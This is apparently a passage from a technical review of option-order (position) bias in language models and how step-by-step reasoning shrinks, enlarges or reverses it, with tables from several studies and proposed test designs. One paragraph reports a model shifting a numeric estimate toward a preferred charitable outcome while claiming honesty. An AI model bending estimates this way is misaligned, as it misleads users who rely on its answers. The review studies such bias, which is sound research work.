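Reasoning could reduce, increase, reverse or not affect a position preference. The spread, which is the gap in accuracy between the best and worst positions, can't be used to identify a reversal because it has no direction. Suppose a model answering directly gets 75% of questions right with the correct option first and 65% with it last. With reasoning, it gets 74% with the correct option first and 78% with it last. The middle positions fall in between both times. The model's preference has moved from early options to later ones, but the spread has dropped from 10 points to 4, which could be mistaken for a simple improvement. To detect the reversal, a tester needs the accuracy at each position under both prompts.

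A smaller spread doesn't have to mean a weaker preference either. Ok and colleagues show that, when a tester runs every rotation of the options,

spread = flip rate × (h_best − h_worst)

where h is the share of the flipping questions that the model gets right when the correct option is in a given position. If 40% of questions flip, and h is 0.4 higher at A than at D, the spread is 16 points. Now suppose that reasoning settles most of those questions and only 10% still flip. The spread falls to 4 points, even if the model favours A just as strongly on the questions that remain.

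### Exam questions: the effect usually shrinks

Gupta and Chong, in *Answer Positioning Biases in Large Language Model Responses to Medical Multiple-Choice Questions*, tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, both now several generations old, on 3,819 questions from MedQA, a medical benchmark. They put the correct answer at A, B, C and D in turn. Each model answered once from the question alone and once with the added instruction "Think step-by-step."

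| Model | Accuracy, direct | Accuracy, reasoning | Spread, direct | Spread, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 57.5% | 67.1% | 16.3 points | 5.5 points |
| GPT-4 | 69.2% | 80.4% | 15.6 points | 2.9 points |

Better accuracy explains only part of the change. With step-by-step reasoning, GPT-3.5 made about a quarter fewer errors and GPT-4 about a third fewer, but their spreads fell by two thirds and four fifths, respectively.

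Without reasoning, both models did best when the correct answer was at A. GPT-4 did significantly better at A than at each of the other positions, while GPT-3.5's results at D differed significantly from those at A, B and C. With reasoning, the only significant difference that Gupta and Chong report is between A and D for GPT-3.5. They don't say which position was best with reasoning, and they report no preference for later options. Their experiment is therefore good evidence that the effect shrank, but it doesn't show whether the best position changed. For GPT-4, a change would hardly have mattered, because its best and worst positions differed by only 2.9 points.

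Li and colleagues made the same comparison on MMLU with eight newer models. The table gives the models' spreads in points. For the last two columns, the prompt included solved questions as examples, and only the examples for the last column included written reasoning.

| Model | Direct | Reasoning | Direct, five examples | Reasoning, five examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 15.3 | 5.1 | 56.9 | 5.5 |
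| Qwen3-8B | 6.6 | 5.0 | 6.2 | 3.7 |
| Qwen3-30B | 8.6 | 3.4 | 19.8 | 1.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.8 | 2.9 | 3.4 | 1.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 12.1 | 2.7 | 10.1 | 1.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1.6 | 3.4 | 10.1 | 1.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 8.1 | 1.5 | 7.2 | 1.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 3.6 | 2.2 | 8.1 |

With no examples, reasoning shrank the spread in six models, left it unchanged in GPT-5.2 and doubled it in DeepSeek-V3.2. Each figure comes from about 14,000 questions per position, so chance alone would produce a spread of less than a point. The DeepSeek increase is therefore probably real, though small. With five examples, reasoning shrank the spread in seven models and widened it in GPT-5.2. GPT-5.2's spread with five examples and reasoning, 8.1 points, is the largest in either reasoning column, although Li and colleagues describe the bias in this condition as consistently low.

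The models in these tests mostly preferred earlier options. Qwen3-1.7B's accuracy, for example, fell 56.9 points when the correct answer moved from A to B. Li and colleagues say, without separating the two prompts, that accuracy on multiple-choice questions was generally best when the correct answer came first. This doesn't support a general shift toward later options, though an individual model could still have shifted.

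The small spreads may also be specific to English. Li and colleagues ran the reasoning prompt on translated questions, 1,425 per language. Qwen3-32B's spread was 2.9 points in English and 29.5 in Arabic, and GPT-5.2's was 3.6 in English and 20.8 in Chinese. The researchers give no direct-answering figures for these languages, so reasoning may have reduced a larger spread there or had no effect.

Step-by-step prompting had mixed effects on older models. *HANS, are you clever?* (2023) found that models of that time strongly preferred option A. Step-by-step prompts made Llama 2 and Vicuna more stable but did not do the same for Alpaca or Falcon. *Serial Position Effects of Large Language Models* (Guo and Vosoughi, 2025) tested chain-of-thought prompting as one of several remedies for preferences for early or late positions, and its effectiveness also varied.

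### Models that lean harder on the same letter

The main example of a larger preference for early options is MedGemma 4B, the small medical model in *When Chain-of-Thought Backfires*. It answered 4,183 questions from Indian medical entrance exams, with the options in their original order. The table shows how often it chose each letter.

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 32.2% | 25.1% | 21.4% | 21.3% |
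| Direct | 45.9% | 22.1% | 17.8% | 14.2% |
| Reasoning | 52.3% | 19.4% | 15.7% | 12.6% |
| Direct, three examples | 76.0% | 12.0% | 7.0% | 5.0% |
| Reasoning, three examples | 68.4% | 15.2% | 9.8% | 6.6% |

Without examples, reasoning moved answers toward A and away from every other letter. With three examples in the prompt it did the reverse, although the model still answered A more than twice as often as A was correct. The same model on the same questions therefore belongs under "larger" with one prompt and under "smaller" with another. It never came near a late preference. (The paper's summary scores for bias don't match these shares, but they rise and fall in the same places.)

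The rise without examples in the prompt may come from how the researchers extracted the answers. They stopped the model after 256 tokens and took the first valid letter in its reply. If a reply discussed option A first and was cut off before reaching a conclusion, they could have recorded it as an answer of A. About 270 such replies would account for the whole rise from 45.9% to 52.3%.

The candidiasis question described earlier may be one of these cases. The model reached the token limit while it was still going through the options, and the recorded answer was A. The example seemed to show the model rejecting tuberculosis in writing and then choosing it anyway, but the cutoff makes it weaker evidence of that.

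Taking the last letter in a reply would create the opposite problem. Ok and colleagues look for the latest explicit statement of an answer and, if there is none, take the last letter standing on its own. If a reply breaks off partway through the list of options, this fallback records whichever option the model had reached. The same unfinished reply can therefore count as an early choice under a first-letter rule and a later choice under this one. Two of their main results held when they dropped the tests that relied mostly on the fallback, but neither concerned the direction of the preference. A study that claims a shift in direction should report how many replies reached an answer.

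A different way of reading the answer produced a far more extreme result. Moore, Roberts and colleagues (2024), in *Reasoning Beyond Bias*, had Llama 3.1 8B answer MMLU questions as follows:

1. The model writes up to 100 tokens of reasoning.
2. The researchers ask it, separately for each option, whether that option is the most correct, and record the probability of "Yes".
3. They average over ten trials and take the option with the highest probability as the answer.

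The model favoured C and avoided D even without the reasoning step. When the step was added, it chose C almost exclusively and never chose D, although the correct answers are spread nearly evenly over the four letters. Moore and colleagues compare this to confirmation bias, with the model picking an option immediately and then writing reasons for it.

This is a stronger preference for the same letter, C, rather than a shift toward later options. C is in the second half of the list, but the model never picks the last option. A model that nearly always answers C gets about 25% of MMLU right, far below what Llama 3.1 8B scores in ordinary tests, so the 100-token limit or the separate yes-or-no questions probably caused much of the effect.

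Moore and colleagues also measured the probability the model assigned to each letter when all four options contained the same placeholder word. A was the most probable and C the least, nearly the reverse of the model's choices on real questions. The researchers do not explain why. GPT-3.5's preference on null prompts likewise did not carry over to real questions.

### A reversal on investment choices

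The evidence for a reversal comes mainly from economics. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, asked models to choose between two investment portfolios, each with an expected return and a standard deviation, which measures risk. For example, one might have an expected return of 5% and a standard deviation of 10%, and the other 12% and 20%. The better choice depends on how much risk the investor will accept, so there is no single correct answer.

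They showed each pair of portfolios twice, in opposite orders, and measured the log-odds of answering A (the logarithm of the ratio of A's probability to B's). Swapping the portfolios reverses the effect of their appeal on the log-odds but not the effect of a preference for the first position, so averaging the two measurements isolates the position preference. If the log-odds of A are 2.0 in one order and −1.0 in the other, the position estimate is 0.5.

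A positive estimate means a preference for the first option, which always carried the letter A, and a negative one a preference for the second. When a model finds two portfolios equally attractive, an estimate of α gives the first one a probability of

1 / (1 + e^(−α))

Buchanan and Foster estimated α for four small open models, with and without an instruction to explain their reasoning before choosing.

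| Model | α, direct | α, reasoning | Worth in return, direct | Worth in return, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | +0.17 | +2.63 | 4.5 points | 14.4 points |
| Ministral 3 8B | +0.38 | +1.52 | 3.9 points | 6.4 points |
| Gemma 2 9B | +0.72 | +2.13 | 2.9 points | 8.2 points |
| Qwen 3 8B | +0.30 | −1.14 | 1.0 point | −1.9 points |

In the first three models, reasoning greatly strengthened the preference for earlier options. Llama's probability of choosing the first of two equally attractive portfolios rose from 54% without reasoning to 93% with it, while Qwen's fell from 58% to 24%.

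The raw estimates overstate the growth, because reasoning also made most of the models more decisive about the portfolios themselves. To correct for this, the last two columns divide α by the amount that one percentage point of expected return adds to a portfolio's score, using Buchanan and Foster's estimates. The result is the extra expected return that would raise a portfolio's score as much as being in first place does, with the risk term held fixed. On this measure, Llama's preference roughly tripled, while its raw estimate grew fifteenfold, and Ministral's preference grew by about two thirds. All three models still favoured the first place more with reasoning than without it.

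Qwen's reversal with reasoning depends on which pairs are used. The estimates in the table come from 680 pairs that Buchanan and Foster selected to measure attitudes to risk as precisely as possible. They also tested the models without reasoning on ten random sets of pairs. Qwen favoured the second place in all ten, with estimates between −1.06 and −0.92, almost as negative as its estimate with reasoning on the selected pairs. The other three models favoured the first place without reasoning on both kinds of pairs.

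Gemma 4 31B, which was not among the four models in the reasoning test, also preferred later options when it answered without reasoning. Its estimate was −0.57 on the selected pairs and about −0.72 on the random ones.

### Reasoning models as judges

The most direct source for the claim that reasoning produces a preference for later options is research on judging, in which a model picks the better of two answers to the same request. In *Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Lou and colleagues (2025) tested five judges on four sets of answer pairs in which people had marked the better answer. They placed that answer first in one run and second in another. Two of the judges were reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and R1-70b (a version of Llama 3.3 70B trained on R1's reasoning). The table shows how often each judge agreed with the human choice on two of the sets.

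| Judge | Emerton, better answer first / second | Orca, better answer first / second |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 84% / 70% | 73% / 69% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 90% / 65% | 76% / 73% |
| R1-70b (reasoning) | 61% / 72% | 73% / 68% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 39% / 93% | 59% / 91% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 60% / 85% | 71% / 82% |

Wang and colleagues conclude that reasoning models consistently favour the answer in the last position. DeepSeek-R1 favoured it on all four sets, but DeepSeek-V3, a model from the same family without the long reasoning, favoured it far more. V3's accuracy was higher when the better answer came second than when it came first, by 54 and 32 points on the two sets in the table and by 32 and 20 points on the other two. R1's gaps, in the same order, were 25, 11, 3 and 5 points. If reasoning caused the preference, R1 should have the larger gaps. Wang and colleagues note that V3 behaves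 similarly and suggest that the two models share training data, which would also mean that the preference didn't come from the reasoning itself.

The Llama pair fits their conclusion better. On Emerton, Llama 3.3 scored 25 points higher when the better answer came first, while R1-70b scored 11 points higher when it came second. This shift from early to late didn't appear on Orca, where both models scored slightly higher with the better answer first. The two models also had different training, so comparing them can't show how asking either one to reason would affect its answers.

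Small differences in these figures may be noise. On the Py set, GPT-4o agreed with people 82% of the time when the better answer always came first and 76% when it always came second. The original arrangement mixes the two orders, so its score should normally fall between those two figures, but it was 84%.

### Inserting "wait, wait, wait" between the answers

Wang and colleagues suspected that models treat earlier text as reasoning and later text as the conclusion, since training examples with reasoning usually follow that order. To test this, they inserted the phrase "wait, wait, wait... let me think about it" between the two answers and ran the judges again. The DeepSeek models then favored the second answer even more. Wang and colleagues call this superficial reflection bias, because a phrase that only imitates reflection changed the models' judgments.

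The test shows that a cue phrase in the prompt can strengthen a model's preference for later options. It is much weaker evidence about chain-of-thought prompting, because the researchers wrote the phrase and placed it among the options, whereas a model's own reasoning comes after them. DeepSeek-V3 also responded to the phrase.

Another possible explanation is that the phrase, coming straight after the first answer, can read as though the writer had begun to doubt that answer, and a judge might reasonably mark it down. Two controls would help separate these explanations: neutral text of the same length between the answers, and the same phrase after the second answer. If the phrase lowered the second answer's chances when it came last, doubt about the preceding answer would be the better explanation.

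### Why results on pairs may not carry over to exam questions

In the same study, Wang and colleagues also gave the judges factual questions from MMLU-Pro, with ten options each, and put the correct option first or last. This time DeepSeek-V3 did better when the correct option was first, which is a good reason for caution about applying the result above to exams.

| Subject | DeepSeek-V3, correct option first | DeepSeek-V3, correct option last |
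|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 62% | 50% |
| Chemistry | 57% | 37% |
| History | 69% | 61% |
| Psychology | 80% | 73% |

The model that most strongly preferred later options in pairwise comparisons preferred earlier ones on questions with a correct answer. DeepSeek-R1 showed hardly any preference on the chemistry questions, scoring 92% with the correct option first and 91% with it last. The figures for R1-70b are less useful because something probably went wrong in reading its answers. Its psychology accuracy was about 9% with the options in their original order, but over 70% on the same subject elsewhere in the study.

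As noted earlier, position also affects the choice less when one option is clearly better. To measure how much less, Buchanan and Foster showed seven open models pairs of portfolios in both orders and had them answer directly. They counted how often a model picked the same position both times, which means that position decided the choice. They compared three kinds of pairs: one portfolio better on both return and risk, a trade-off between return and risk, and two portfolios that the model valued about equally.

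| Pair | Choices decided by position |
|---|---|
| One portfolio better on both counts | 0% |
| Trade-off between return and risk | 14% |
| About equally valuable | 42% |

The zero in the first row means 0 of 1,260 comparisons, even though the same models' scores showed a position preference throughout. Exam questions that a model understands are like the comparisons in that row, so the large position estimates from the reasoning test don't predict a similarly large loss of accuracy on an exam.

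Experiments with two options also can't show which position a model would prefer in a longer list. The second of two options is the later one, the last one and the one labelled B, so a preference for it could reflect any of these. In Moore and colleagues' test, Llama 3.1 8B favoured C and avoided D, which no experiment on pairs could have predicted. Buchanan and Foster found that the same model preferred earlier options, but the two results don't contradict each other because the studies differed in their tasks, number of options and way of reading the answer.

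Reasoning probably also has a different effect in the two kinds of task. On a medical or mathematical question, it can produce a fact or result that rules out the wrong options, so fewer answers depend on position. When two portfolios or two drafts are about equally good, no such fact or result exists. The model can write a reasonable argument for either one, and if it starts with the argument for the option it already favours, the reasoning will make it more certain of that option without reducing the effect of order.

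## Does longer reasoning shrink the position effect or enlarge it?

Models that reason before answering are usually less affected by the order of the options, but order may matter most on the questions where a model reasons longest. Both can be true because hard questions lead to longer reasoning and also make the answer more likely to depend on order. A correlation between reasoning length and position bias therefore doesn't show that longer reasoning causes the bias.

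### Two studies from 2026

In *More Thinking, More Bias* (2026), Xiao Wang reports that position bias rises with reasoning length in 12 of 13 configurations, with partial correlations of 0.11 to 0.41. A partial correlation measures how closely two quantities are related after the influence of a third is removed. Squaring these values shows that reasoning length accounts for about 1% to 17% of the variation in position bias that remains after this adjustment.

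Li and colleagues reach nearly the opposite conclusion, calling "thinking models" (their name for reasoning models) "nearly immune" to position bias. Their evidence on multiple-choice questions is narrower than that claim, because they switched on the long-reasoning mode for only two models, DeepSeek-V3.2 and DeepSeek-V4. The spreads reported earlier, including those with step-by-step prompting, all come from models with that mode switched off. The table gives the two models' spreads, in points, with step-by-step prompting alone, to show how much room each had to improve.

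| Model | English | Chinese | Arabic | Japanese | Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 3.4 | 7.6 | 9.0 | 12.4 | 6.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 1.5 | 2.2 | 3.2 | 3.4 | 1.6 |

V3.2's accuracy became more even across positions with the mode on. V4's was already nearly even, so it had little room to improve. V4 was also less accurate with the mode on, and Li and colleagues suggest that it overthought simple questions. For multiple-choice questions, the claim of near immunity therefore rests mainly on an improvement in one model.

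Their other evidence on thinking models is about the order of documents. They gave the models a question and 20 documents, only one of which contained the answer, and tested that document in five different positions. Most models did best when it was near the beginning or end and worst when it was in the middle, whereas on multiple-choice questions they generally did best when the correct option came first. The two DeepSeek models' accuracy again varied less with position when the long-reasoning mode was on.

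Li and colleagues looked at 65 document questions on which V3.2 did better with that mode. Without it, the model failed to reconcile conflicting documents in 38% of cases and did not cite the most relevant document in another 28%. They found no clear reason for the remaining third. Picking one passage out of 160, as in Lin and colleagues' tests, is a similar task, but these errors have no close counterpart in a question with four short options, so the document results only weakly support a claim about ordinary exam questions.

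### How both results can hold

Li and colleagues compare models and modes by their average over a whole test, whereas a correlation with length within one configuration compares individual questions. The two comparisons can give opposite results, as in this invented test of 100 questions.

| | 80 easy questions | 20 hard questions | All 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flip rate, direct answering | 20% | 60% | 28% |
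| Flip rate, with reasoning | 2% | 40% | 9.6% |
| Average reasoning length | 500 tokens | 4,000 tokens | 1,200 tokens |

Reasoning lowers the flip rate on both kinds of question and cuts the average by about two thirds. Yet among the reasoned answers, those with long reasoning flip 20 times as often as those with short reasoning. Someone who saw only the reasoned answers might conclude that long reasoning made the model more sensitive to order.

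Real models tend to write more on harder tasks. In *The First Impression Problem* (Dang, Li and colleagues, 2025), DeepSeek-R1 wrote about 650 tokens when counting letters in a word and was right 99% of the time. On logic questions with four options, it wrote about 3,600 tokens and was right 54% of the time.

The average position effect can also be small even when the effect on a few hard questions is large. This is a particular risk with the strongest models on MMLU, because few of its questions are hard for them.

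Compared with direct answering, reasoning can shrink or enlarge the position effect. In judging tests by Wang and colleagues, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 had smaller position gaps than DeepSeek-V3. But when Buchanan and Foster tested four small models on choices between investments, reasoning increased the position preference in all four and also reversed its direction in one.

### A correlation that can arise without any preference

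A model can answer the same prompt differently from one run to the next, which can distort bias scores computed separately for each question.

Imagine a model with no position preference at all. On one question, it has a 50% chance of being right in any order. If a researcher asks it once in each of four orders, there is an 87.5% chance that it will be right in some orders and wrong in others:

1 − 0.5⁴ − 0.5⁴ = 0.875

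When the model has a 99% chance of being right, the corresponding figure is only 4%. A score based on one answer per order would therefore make the uncertain question look far more biased, although order affects neither question. If the model also reasons longer when it is uncertain, the score will rise with the length of the reasoning. Asking each question several times in each order would separate random variation from the effect of order, but this takes a lot of computation when every answer is thousands of tokens long.

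Controlling for accuracy as a stand-in for difficulty only partly solves this problem. If the model gets a question right in all four orders, its answer never changed. If it is right in only one, two or three orders, its answer must have changed, and if it is always wrong, it may have switched between wrong options. Sensitivity to order is therefore highest at intermediate accuracy, but an ordinary partial correlation removes only a linear relationship. Some of the effect of difficulty would remain and could be mistaken for an effect of reasoning length.

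### What else makes a model reason longer

Dang and colleagues studied another source of long reasoning, a conflict between the model's first guess and the answer it reasons its way to. They tested DeepSeek-R1 and two smaller reasoning models as follows:

1. They closed the model's reasoning before it began, so that it had to answer at once, and collected 64 such guesses for each question.
2. They let the model reason normally and recorded its final answer.
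3. For multiple-choice questions, they calculated the share of guesses that differed from the final answer.
4. They divided the questions into two halves by that share and compared the length of the reasoning.

The table shows the results for the logic questions, some of which have more than one correct option.

| Model | Length with less conflict | Length with more conflict | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
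| DeepSeek-R1 | 2,966 tokens | 4,214 tokens | 42% |
| QwQ-32B | 5,695 tokens | 7,167 tokens | 26% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 5,714 tokens | 6,928 tokens | 21% |

They did not reorder the options, but the result suggests how a position preference could lengthen reasoning. If a model's first guess is biased towards A, the guess will conflict with the reasoning whenever the reasoning leads to another option. The model would then write more on the questions where its preference had distorted the first guess most. If the reasoning corrected most of these guesses but missed a few, the bias left in the final answers would be concentrated in the long traces, even though reasoning had reduced it overall.

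Difficulty is again a possible explanation, since first guesses are more often wrong on hard questions. Dang and colleagues argue against it because the model did almost the same amount of reasoning before first reaching an answer, whatever the level of conflict. This is some evidence against difficulty, but a model may not need more reasoning to reach a first answer on a hard question.

Their interventions are stronger evidence. The 14-billion-parameter model reasoned for longer after they trained wrong guesses into it, and for less time after they trained in correct ones. In another test, they deleted the question from the prompt as soon as the model first reached an answer. On the logic questions, this cut the reasoning after that point by 33%, and accuracy rose from 27.2% to 29.3%. However, almost four fifths of the reasoning came before the first answer, so the whole trace was only about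 7% shorter. Reflection prompted by a bad guess can therefore account for only a modest part of the reasoning's length on these questions.

A model's values can have a similar effect. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) asked models for estimates, such as the number of spots on all living giraffes. The user said that a bet would send money to a good cause or a bad one, depending on which side of a threshold the estimate fell. In one case, the good cause would get the money if the estimate was below 40 million. Claude Opus 4.6 first estimated 54 million, then revised its assumptions and got 52.6, 48, 41 and finally 36 million, while repeating that it was giving an honest estimate.

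The bias probably made this reasoning longer, because a first estimate of 36 million would have needed no revision. In such a case, the bias causes the extra length rather than the other way around. This single example concerns an estimate, not a choice from a list, so it is not direct evidence about option order.

### Order itself changes the length

*Tampered ML* (Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest evidence that option order affects reasoning length. Models compared pairs of proposals for machine-learning experiments, each typically about 1,050 words long. One proposal described an experiment from a published paper, and the other was a copy with a methodological flaw added, which changed about 2% of the text. The models saw each pair in both orders and had to pick the sounder proposal each time.

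To keep accuracy from affecting the comparison, Ebadian and colleagues looked only at pairs that a model judged correctly in both orders. Several models still reasoned longer and reported less confidence when the sound proposal came second. The difference was largest in the Claude Opus models, visible in GPT-5.5, and much weaker in GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. On pairs where reported confidence was the same in both orders, Opus 4.6, 4.7 and 5, Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 still reasoned longer with the sound proposal second. Extra reasoning therefore can't be the whole reason for the lower confidence.

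Option order complicates any study that treats reasoning length as a cause of position bias. If putting the better option second both lengthens the reasoning and makes a wrong answer more likely, length and bias will rise together even though neither causes the other. Comparing the same question across orders would remove differences in difficulty but not this problem.

### When the experimenter sets the length

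A better test would assign different amounts of reasoning to the same questions. Kraishan (2026), in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, did this for six biases from human psychology, such as anchoring, in which an irrelevant number pulls an estimate towards it. Option order was not one of the six. The models read neutral and biased versions of 30 management scenarios and answered on a numbered scale. Kraishan requested limits from 0 to 8,192 reasoning tokens and recorded the average number the models used.

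| Requested ceiling | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-5.1 | DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen3, thinking version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1,188 | 1,074 |
| 1,024 | 437 | 116 | 1,555 | 1,321 |
| 4,096 | 575 | 118 | 1,605 | 1,440 |
| 8,192 | 620 | 118 | 1,617 | 1,436 |

Once reasoning was on, the token ceilings barely controlled its length. GPT-5.1 used the same amount of reasoning under all three positive ceilings because the service converted them to the same effort level, so comparing its answers across those ceilings would not test the effect of reasoning length. DeepSeek-R1 exceeded the 1,024-token ceiling on 79% of calls.

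Kraishan therefore used the actual token counts and compared each scenario with itself across settings, which holds its difficulty constant. No model's bias reliably fell as its reasoning got longer. Claude's bias rose by 0.003 on a scale from 0 to 1 each time the reasoning doubled in length, which was indistinguishable from no change. GPT-5.1's bias also rose, but the increase was statistically significant in one analysis and not in another.

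These results are evidence against a general rule that more reasoning removes bias, and they give little support to the idea that it adds bias. However, they cover a narrow range of lengths, since Claude averaged no more than 620 tokens. The content of the reasoning may matter more than its length. An instruction to restate every number in the prompt before answering lowered anchoring in all five scenarios that tested for it, although with so few scenarios the result fell just short of significance (p = 0.057).

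Even when a length control works, it is hard to tell from finished reasoning traces whether a shorter setting changes how well the model reasons or just makes it stop sooner. *Shorter Reasoning, Earlier Answers?* (2026) raises this problem and instead compares answers after equal amounts of reasoning, on 198 graduate-level science questions.

To test how the position effect changes with reasoning length, a researcher could cut each trace after 500 tokens, then 1,000 and so on, and have the model answer at each cut. The comparison would need to use the same questions at every cut, because only hard questions have traces long enough to reach the later ones. An early cut could also bias the answer toward A or B if the model hasn't yet discussed C and D.

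*Counterfactual resampling*, which a LessWrong post with the title *counterfactual resampling to analyse model behaviour* applies to bets like the one about giraffes, suggests a cleaner design. Adapted to option order, it would work like this:

1. Ask a question with the options in one order and record the reasoning.
2. Cut the reasoning after a chosen share of its sentences.
3. Have the model continue from the cut several times with the original prompt, and several times with a prompt that lists the options in another order.
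4. Compare the final answers, then repeat with later cuts.

If changing the option order in the prompt changes the answer after an early cut in the reasoning but not after a late one, the list no longer directly affects the answer by the late cut. Any remaining bias must come through the text already written. If changing the order still changes the answer after a late cut, the model is still responding to the list itself. Both continuations start from the same question and the same amount of reasoning, so neither difficulty nor length can explain a difference between them. The recorded reasoning would have to refer to options by their content, because "B is wrong" would point to a different option once the list changed.

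### Recent strong models

*AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* tested eight reasoning models on 1,037 law school admission questions, each with five options. The middle column below shows how often shuffling the options changed an answer from right to wrong or from wrong to right. The last column comes from a separate test in which each model answered every question five times with the options in their original order.

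| Model | Accuracy | Changed after shuffle | Five runs not unanimous |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 98.8% | 0.5% | 7.2% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 97.9% | 1.1% | 8.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.7% | 2.4% | 5.1% |
| QwQ-32B | 93.2% | 6.2% | 11.1% |
| R1 Distill Llama 8B | 63.2% | 25.0% | 55.4% |
| R1 Distill 7B | 56.7% | 29.7% | 64.7% |

If five answers are not all the same, at least four of the ten pairs differ. For R1 Distill 7B, at least 26% of pairs of runs in the same order therefore gave different answers, close to the 29.7% that changed after the shuffle. For GPT-5, the minimum is 2.9%, more than the shuffle changed. The comparison is rough because the figures for repeated runs also include changes from one wrong option to another, but random variation could explain most of the changes after the shuffle. Ok and colleagues' reruns of GPT-6.1-sol also suggested this, but the reruns of Grok 4 in *Medmarks*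 did not.

The two small models in the table were trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning and write long traces in the same style, yet their answers are far less stable. Long reasoning is evidently not enough to make answers consistent. The study also switched off reasoning in GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, which lowered their accuracy to 95.5% and 95.4%. It did not shuffle the options in that condition, so it can't show whether reasoning had reduced the effect of option order in those models.

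The test is also very easy for the strongest models. GPT-5 was 98.8% accurate with five options, so at most 6% of its answers could have flipped. Questions without a right answer avoid this limit. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) gave models from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families choices about nuclear policy and randomised the option order on every run. On one group of about 6,700 two-option choices, GPT took the second option 61.8% of the time, Claude 54.7% and Gemini 49.9%. On another group of 4,265, all three split their choices almost exactly evenly. Claude took the last of three options 36.4% of the time, but with five options it slightly favoured the first, at 22.1%. So strong models still have position preferences, which vary with the set of questions.

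Each pair of proposals in *Tampered ML* has a right answer, but choosing it is hard even for recent reasoning models. Claude Opus 4.6 picked the sound proposal in 66% of single presentations, but did so in both orders for only 43% of pairs. A pair that the model gets right in just one order counts as half in the first figure and nothing in the second, so the 23-point gap means that the model changed its choice with the order on about 46% of pairs. The newer Claude Opus 5 and Fable 5 did so on about one pair in six.

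These rates overstate the effect on ordinary comparisons, because Ebadian and colleagues had removed pairs that several models solved in both orders. They also mostly asked once per order, so some of the changes are random. But models that got only one order right usually did so when the sound proposal came first, which randomness can't explain. Most of those correct answers weren't lucky guesses either. In 92% of such cases, Opus 4.6's explanation identified the planted flaw, so the model could find the flaw in one order and still chose the flawed proposal in the other.

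The newer models were less sensitive to order largely because they made fewer mistakes. About two thirds of Opus 4.6's wrong choices were on pairs that it judged correctly in the other order. For Opus 5 and Fable 5, that share was between 55% and 75%, a range that reflects rounding in the figures. Order may therefore matter about as much in their mistakes as it did in Opus 4.6's.

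## Can false acceptance explain both the early and the late preference?

False acceptance can produce either preference, because a model that accepts several options still has to choose one of them. If it chooses the first option it accepted, it favours early options, and if it chooses the last, it favours late ones. The direction of the preference depends on how the model chooses among accepted options, not on how often it accepts wrong ones. There is little direct evidence that reasoning changes how the model chooses, and several other explanations can account for late choices without false acceptance.

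### A reasoner that checks every option

Suppose a reasoner writes a verdict on every option in turn and answers with the latest one it accepted. As in the earlier illustration, it accepts the correct option with probability a and each wrong option with probability f, and it guesses if it rejects them all. Only wrong options below the correct one can now displace it. With the correct option at position j, there are K − j of those, so

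accuracy at position j = a(1 − f)^(K−j) + (1 − a)(1 − f)^(K−1) / K

This is the first-accept formula with the list turned upside down.

Another reasoner might choose at random among the options it accepted. If it accepts the correct option and n wrong ones, it is right with probability 1/(n + 1). Averaging over the possible values of n gives the same accuracy at every position:

accuracy = a(1 − (1 − f)^K) / (Kf) + (1 − a)(1 − f)^(K−1) / K

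The table assumes four options, a = 0.9 and f = 0.1. In the last row, the reasoner takes the first accepted option on half the questions and the last accepted option on the other half.

| Rule | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First accepted | 91.8% | 82.8% | 74.7% | 67.4% | 79.2% |
| Latest accepted | 67.4% | 74.7% | 82.8% | 91.8% | 79.2% |
| Random accepted | 79.2% | 79.2% | 79.2% | 79.2% | 79.2% |
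| Even mixture | 79.6% | 78.8% | 78.8% | 79.6% | 79.2% |

The rules have the same average accuracy because none of them uses an option's content after the reasoner has accepted or rejected it. If the reasoner accepts the correct option and one wrong one, the correct option comes before the wrong one in half of the balanced orders and after it in the other half. The rules can therefore be distinguished by how accuracy varies with the correct option's position, but not by average accuracy.

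The mixture gives a U-shaped accuracy curve so shallow that a test with 1,000 questions would probably not detect it. The U is easier to see with ten options and the same acceptance rates, where accuracy is 62.8% at either end and 56.5% in the middle.

The gap between first and last place is

(2w − 1) × a(1 − (1 − f)^(K−1))

where w is the share of questions on which the reasoner takes the first accepted option. At w = 1 the gap is 24.4 points, and at w = 0.6 it is only 4.9. A small gap can therefore mean that the model rarely accepts wrong options, or that it accepts them often and has no consistent rule for choosing among them.

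If reasoning lowered f from 10% to 2%, the gap would shrink from 24.4 points to 5.3 under either pure rule. This fits the smaller spreads that most exam studies found with reasoning. A reversal would also require w to fall below one half, which hallucinating fewer or more reasons would not cause. There may also be little late preference to explain on such questions, since Li and colleagues found nearly even accuracy with long reasoning switched on.

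### Tests that would separate the rules

Wrong answers are more informative about the rule than right ones. To choose a wrong option, a reasoner must first have rejected the correct one if the wrong option is below it under the first-accept rule, or above it under the last-accept rule. The table shows how often a reasoner would choose each letter under each rule when the correct option is at B, with the same acceptance rates as before.

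| Rule | A | B (correct) | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First accepted | 11.8% | 82.8% | 2.7% | 2.6% |
| Latest accepted | 2.6% | 74.7% | 10.8% | 11.8% |
| Random accepted | 6.9% | 79.2% | 6.9% | 6.9% |
| Even mixture | 7.2% | 78.8% | 6.8% | 7.2% |

A plain preference for A would also put most errors on A here. Moving the correct option to D can distinguish the two explanations, because the first-accept rule would then spread the errors almost evenly, while a preference for A would still put most of them on A.

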